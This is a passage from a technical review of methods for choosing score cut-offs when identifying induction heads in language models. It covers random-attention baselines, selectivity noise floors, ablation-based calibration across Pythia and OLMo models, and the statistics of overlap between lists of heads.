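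To test whether the scores were significant, the researchers simulated random attention using a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes every way of dividing attention among the tokens equally likely. The thresholds for significance at the 0.01 level were 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 at the three context sizes. The researchers concluded that none of these models had formed induction heads.

For a single attending position, this baseline has a simple formula. With n tokens to attend to, the probability that a particular token receives more than x of the attention is (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹, so random attention exceeds

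$$x = 1 - 0.01^{1/(n-1)}$$

one time in a hundred.

| Tokens to attend to | Even share | Level exceeded 1% of the time at one position | Simulated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.045 | – |
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0023 | – |

The simulated thresholds are lower, probably because a prefix-matching score averages over several positions and some of the luck cancels out.

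A score of 0.3 could easily be luck with eight tokens, but with 100 tokens it is 30 times what a head would score by attending equally to every token. Softmax dilution also lowers the scores of working induction heads as the context grows. A fixed cut-off of 0.3 is therefore too lenient on very short tests and may be too strict on very long ones.

On a standard test with 50-token copies, random attention of this kind won't reach a cut-off of 0.3 or even 0.1. Real heads can still score high without doing induction, because their attention patterns aren't random. For example, a head that always attends 49 tokens back does so at every position, so averaging doesn't remove the effect. The simulation can therefore be used to rule out scores that are too low to be meaningful, but not to confirm that a high score comes from matching.

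The number of heads matters too. At the 0.01 level, about ten of 1,024 heads would pass by luck alone.

### Selectivity and a measured noise floor

Xu replaces the raw score with selectivity, which compares a head's attention to B with an even share. The test is the one with a single repeated pair among 256 random tokens. For a context of T tokens with k targets, the definition is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{attention to the targets}}{1/(T-k)}.$$

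Here T is 256 and k is 1, so selectivity is 255 times the attention on B. A selectivity of 50× means an attention weight of about 0.20, and 2× means about 0.008.

Chance selectivity is 1× at every length, but the attention weight needed to reach a 50× cut-off still depends on length. A head would need a weight of about 0.5 with 100 tokens, and no head could reach the cut-off with 40 tokens.

Xu's reported values don't fit this formula. Under this formula, selectivity can't exceed 255× on these sequences, yet Xu reports 681× for an induction head in a 124-million-parameter model and about 98 million× for a previous-token head in Pythia 1B. The code probably divides by the attention the head actually gives to other positions. Xu mentions that the baseline became too small for half precision in early checkpoints, which could not happen to a constant of 1/255.

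If the baseline is the average over all other positions, 50× corresponds to an attention weight of 0.16, only slightly less than 0.20. But if the baseline leaves out the first token (the attention sink), a head with 95% of its attention there could reach 50× with only 0.8% on B, so the cut-off would include heads that are almost idle.

Xu measured how much selectivity arises without induction by replacing the target B with a random position, drawing 500 random targets per model. The 99th percentile of these values is the model's noise floor. In Pythia 1B, the noise floor was 1.98×, and 33 of the 128 heads exceeded it when the target was B.

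*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026), a companion paper, repeated the measurement at five points in Pythia 1B's training. The 99th percentile stayed between 1.45× and 2.08×, but the highest value ranged from 7× to 767×. A head that concentrates its attention on one position produces a very high value whenever the random target happens to be that position. A percentile is therefore usable as a noise floor, unlike the maximum.

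Xu recommends 2× as a preliminary filter. This is above the noise floor of every model tested and leaves 21% to 38% of heads for closer study. This cut-off is far too low to identify induction heads, since a score above the noise floor only shows that a head attends more to B than to a random position.

### Calibrating the cut-off by ablation

To set a stricter cut-off, Xu removed groups of heads and measured how often the model still predicted B:

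1. Measure the induction selectivity of every head.
2. Remove all heads above a high cut-off, such as 100×, and measure how often B is still the model's top prediction.
3. Lower the cut-off step by step, removing more heads each time, until accuracy stops falling.
4. As a control, remove the same number of other heads from the same layers.

The control uses the same layers because some layers affect the output more than others.

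The standard cut-off of 50× came from Pythia 410M. The intact model predicted B in 3.7% of sequences. Removing the eight heads above 100× reduced this to 0.10%, and removing the 11 heads above 50× reduced it to zero. Xu then applied 50× to three larger models and later checked it on each by trying cut-offs of 2×, 10×, 30×, 50× and 100×. The table gives the accuracy in predicting B.

| Model | Intact | Heads above 50× removed | Random heads removed | Cut-off where accuracy stops falling |
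|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 0.25% (3 heads) | 4.40% | 10–30× (11 to 6 heads) |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.05% (3 heads) | 2.20% | 100× (2 heads) |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 0.00% (4 heads) | 1.30% | 30–50× (4 heads) |

A cut-off of 50× captures most of the effect in all three models, so it is a reasonable default for similar models. But the best cut-off differs between the three by a factor of three to ten.

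The baseline accuracies are very low, with the intact models making 81, 20 and 96 correct predictions on 2,000 sequences. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads above 50× left five correct predictions, and removing those above 30× left one. Xu describes these cut-offs as capturing 94% and 99% of the effect, but the difference between them is only four sequences.

Once removing heads has stopped the model from ever predicting B, removing more can't lower its accuracy further, even if those heads normally contribute. The calibration therefore finds a group of heads that the model needs for induction, which may be smaller than the group that does induction.

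In OLMoE, removing four randomly chosen heads cut accuracy from 4.80% to 1.30%. Xu attributes this to the many other induction-related heads in the affected layers. If that is right, a cut-off of 50× misses some of them.

The random controls are unreliable. When Xu removed 11 random heads from Pythia 1B as a control for the 11 heads above 10×, accuracy rose from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. Xu could not identify the heads responsible. Bajaj and colleagues saw something similar in Llama-3.1-8B, and some heads in both models may normally suppress copying. The table reports a single random draw, which is weak evidence of what a typical draw would give.

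Researchers need the attention measurement to tell induction heads from previous-token heads, because ablating either kind can lower accuracy. Induction heads depend on previous-token heads, and removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and to 0.30% in OLMoE.

### Why one label per head fails

Xu also measured selectivity for five other patterns: attention to the first token, the previous token, an earlier copy of the current token, the current token itself, and other nearby tokens. A head can be labelled by the pattern with the highest selectivity, if that selectivity is at least 30×.

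Labelling each head by its strongest attention pattern fails in models where most heads favour the first token. According to Xu's companion paper, "first-token head" was the best label for 58% of the heads in Pythia 1B, 76% in OLMoE and 81% in OLMo 1B by the end of training. A head might put 0.6 of its attention on the first token and 0.3 on B, the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. It would count as a first-token head, although 0.3 is 77 times an even share.

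One head in Pythia 410M had a selectivity of 287× for the first token and 124× for induction, so its best label was "first token". But removing that head alone halved the model's accuracy in predicting B. Among the 80 heads that Xu ranked as most specialised in this model, classifying each head by its best label found only one induction head. Checking all 384 heads for induction selectivity, regardless of their best label, found 11.

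Xu therefore recommends comparing every head with the induction cut-off, whatever else the head does. This also applies to the prefix-matching score, so attention to the sink shouldn't disqualify a head.

### How far does this calibration carry over?

Xu's procedure is the most careful of those in use, but the evidence for its particular numbers is narrow. One researcher produced all of it, using a single fixed batch of test sequences per model. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, of which only 1 billion are active for each token.

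Nobody appears to have checked the 50× cut-off on a model like Llama-3-8B, and the results give little reason to expect it to transfer. The best cut-off differed between models, and so did the share of heads above the noise floor, which was 4.7% in OLMo 1B and 27.3% in OLMoE, although both have 256 heads.

The method transfers to other models more easily than the numbers do. For a larger model, an experimenter could use a repeated block of tokens. Models usually copy a block far more accurately than a single pair, so accuracy would have more room to fall. Measuring the logit of the correct token would also help, because it keeps changing after the top prediction is wrong. Drawing the random control several times at each cut-off would show how much its results vary.

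### Labels or continuous scores?

Labels are convenient, but they discard information, and heads close to the cut-off can change label for trivial reasons. Xu found that some heads stay near the 50× cut-off during training, so they enter and leave the list of induction heads without changing much.

The same paper shows how to check whether this matters by repeating a comparison at different cut-offs. It compared the first induction heads to appear in training with those at the end, and found that only about a third of the heads in the two lists combined appeared in both. This share stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for every cut-off from 30× to 100×, so most of the turnover can't be due to heads with scores near one particular cut-off. For example, two of OLMoE's early heads fell from above 150× to 3× or less.

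Comparing lists of heads also requires knowing how much overlap to expect by chance. Li and colleagues, who proposed the elbow rule, compared their induction heads with the heads that an attribution method identified as important for a task. The overlap was highest in a version of GPT-2 small trained on question answering, where 16.66% of the heads on either list were on both. They suggest that question answering may draw on induction heads because the answers come from the text.

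The lists had 24 and 109 heads, so this overlap is 19 shared heads. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and two random lists of these lengths would share about 18 on average (24 × 109/144). In Llama-3.2-1B, the highest overlap is 13 shared heads, while random lists of the same lengths would share about 20. These overlaps are therefore no evidence that question answering relies on induction heads.

*The Readout Shortcut* (2026) ranks heads by their prefix-matching score multiplied by their copying score, and compares the top 20 with the 20 heads that matter most when small models state the answer to an arithmetic problem. The two lists shared seven heads in a Gemma model and five in a Llama model, and the probability of each overlap arising by chance was below 0.001. In a Qwen model they shared two, which would happen by chance about a third of the time.

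Multiplying the prefix-matching and copying scores avoids choosing two separate cut-offs, but very different heads can get the same product. A head with a prefix-matching score of 0.9 and a copying score of 0.1 gets the same product as a head that scores 0.3 on both, although the first matches prefixes almost perfectly and barely copies. Reporting the two scores separately shows this difference.

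A study can avoid cut-offs by using the scores of all heads, as Bento did when correlating them with a property of the weights. However, a rank correlation gives the difference between the 500th and 600th heads the same weight as the difference between the 1st and 101st. Most heads in a large model score near zero, so the correlation may give little information about the few strong ones. Bento partly addresses this by reporting separately on the ten highest-scoring heads.

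Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results can make evidence look stronger than it is. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) calculates the size of this effect for Gemma 4 31B. Four heads that mattered in ablation tests all ranked in the top 38 of 192 on a text-copying score, which has a 0.0013 probability of happening by chance. Allowing for a choice between lists of 30, 38 and 50 heads raised that probability to 0.0037. Also allowing for a choice between three scores raised it to 0.0133, which is still significant but about ten times the original figure. A fifth head that mattered in ablation tests ranked 114th.

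### Missing a head or including a wrong one

The best cut-off depends on whether including a wrong head or missing a real one would do more harm. If the list is only a set of candidates for further tests, a wrong head wastes a little computing time, while a missed head never gets tested. A low cut-off makes sense in this case, such as Xu's 2× or a prefix-matching score slightly above the noise floor.

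Overlooking some induction heads also distorts experiments that remove them to see what else the model can do. In Pythia 410M, removing only three of the 11 heads above 50× left an accuracy of 0.85%, about a quarter of the original. Someone who removed only those three might conclude that a quarter of the model's copying didn't need induction heads.

If the cut-off is too low, it includes heads that aren't induction heads, and removing them can damage the model in ways unrelated to induction. Comparing against the removal of random heads only partly corrects for this, since a non-induction head with a high induction score may well be more important than a random one. The function-vector heads that rank between the 90th and 95th percentiles of induction scores are an example.

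Including the wrong heads also harms interventions that use the list. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studied heads that retrieve facts from the context in Llama-3.1-8B. When its method had to use a fixed number of heads (10 or 20) and a step needed fewer, the extra heads interfered with the model's output and lowered its question-answering accuracy.

For claims about a group of heads, the safest approach is to remove heads in order of score and show the effect at every step, as Bajaj and colleagues did, so readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off. For a claim about one head, high prefix-matching and copying scores are a sensible minimum, and a direct test of what the head copies should follow.

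A low cut-off is the more cautious choice when a study uses the label to show that heads are not induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used the label this way for its ten opinion heads, but so few heads met its strict cut-off that almost any ten would have fallen below it. The result would probably hold at a low cut-off too, since all ten had copying scores near zero. Still, a study that uses the label to rule heads out should report the lowest cut-off at which its conclusion holds.
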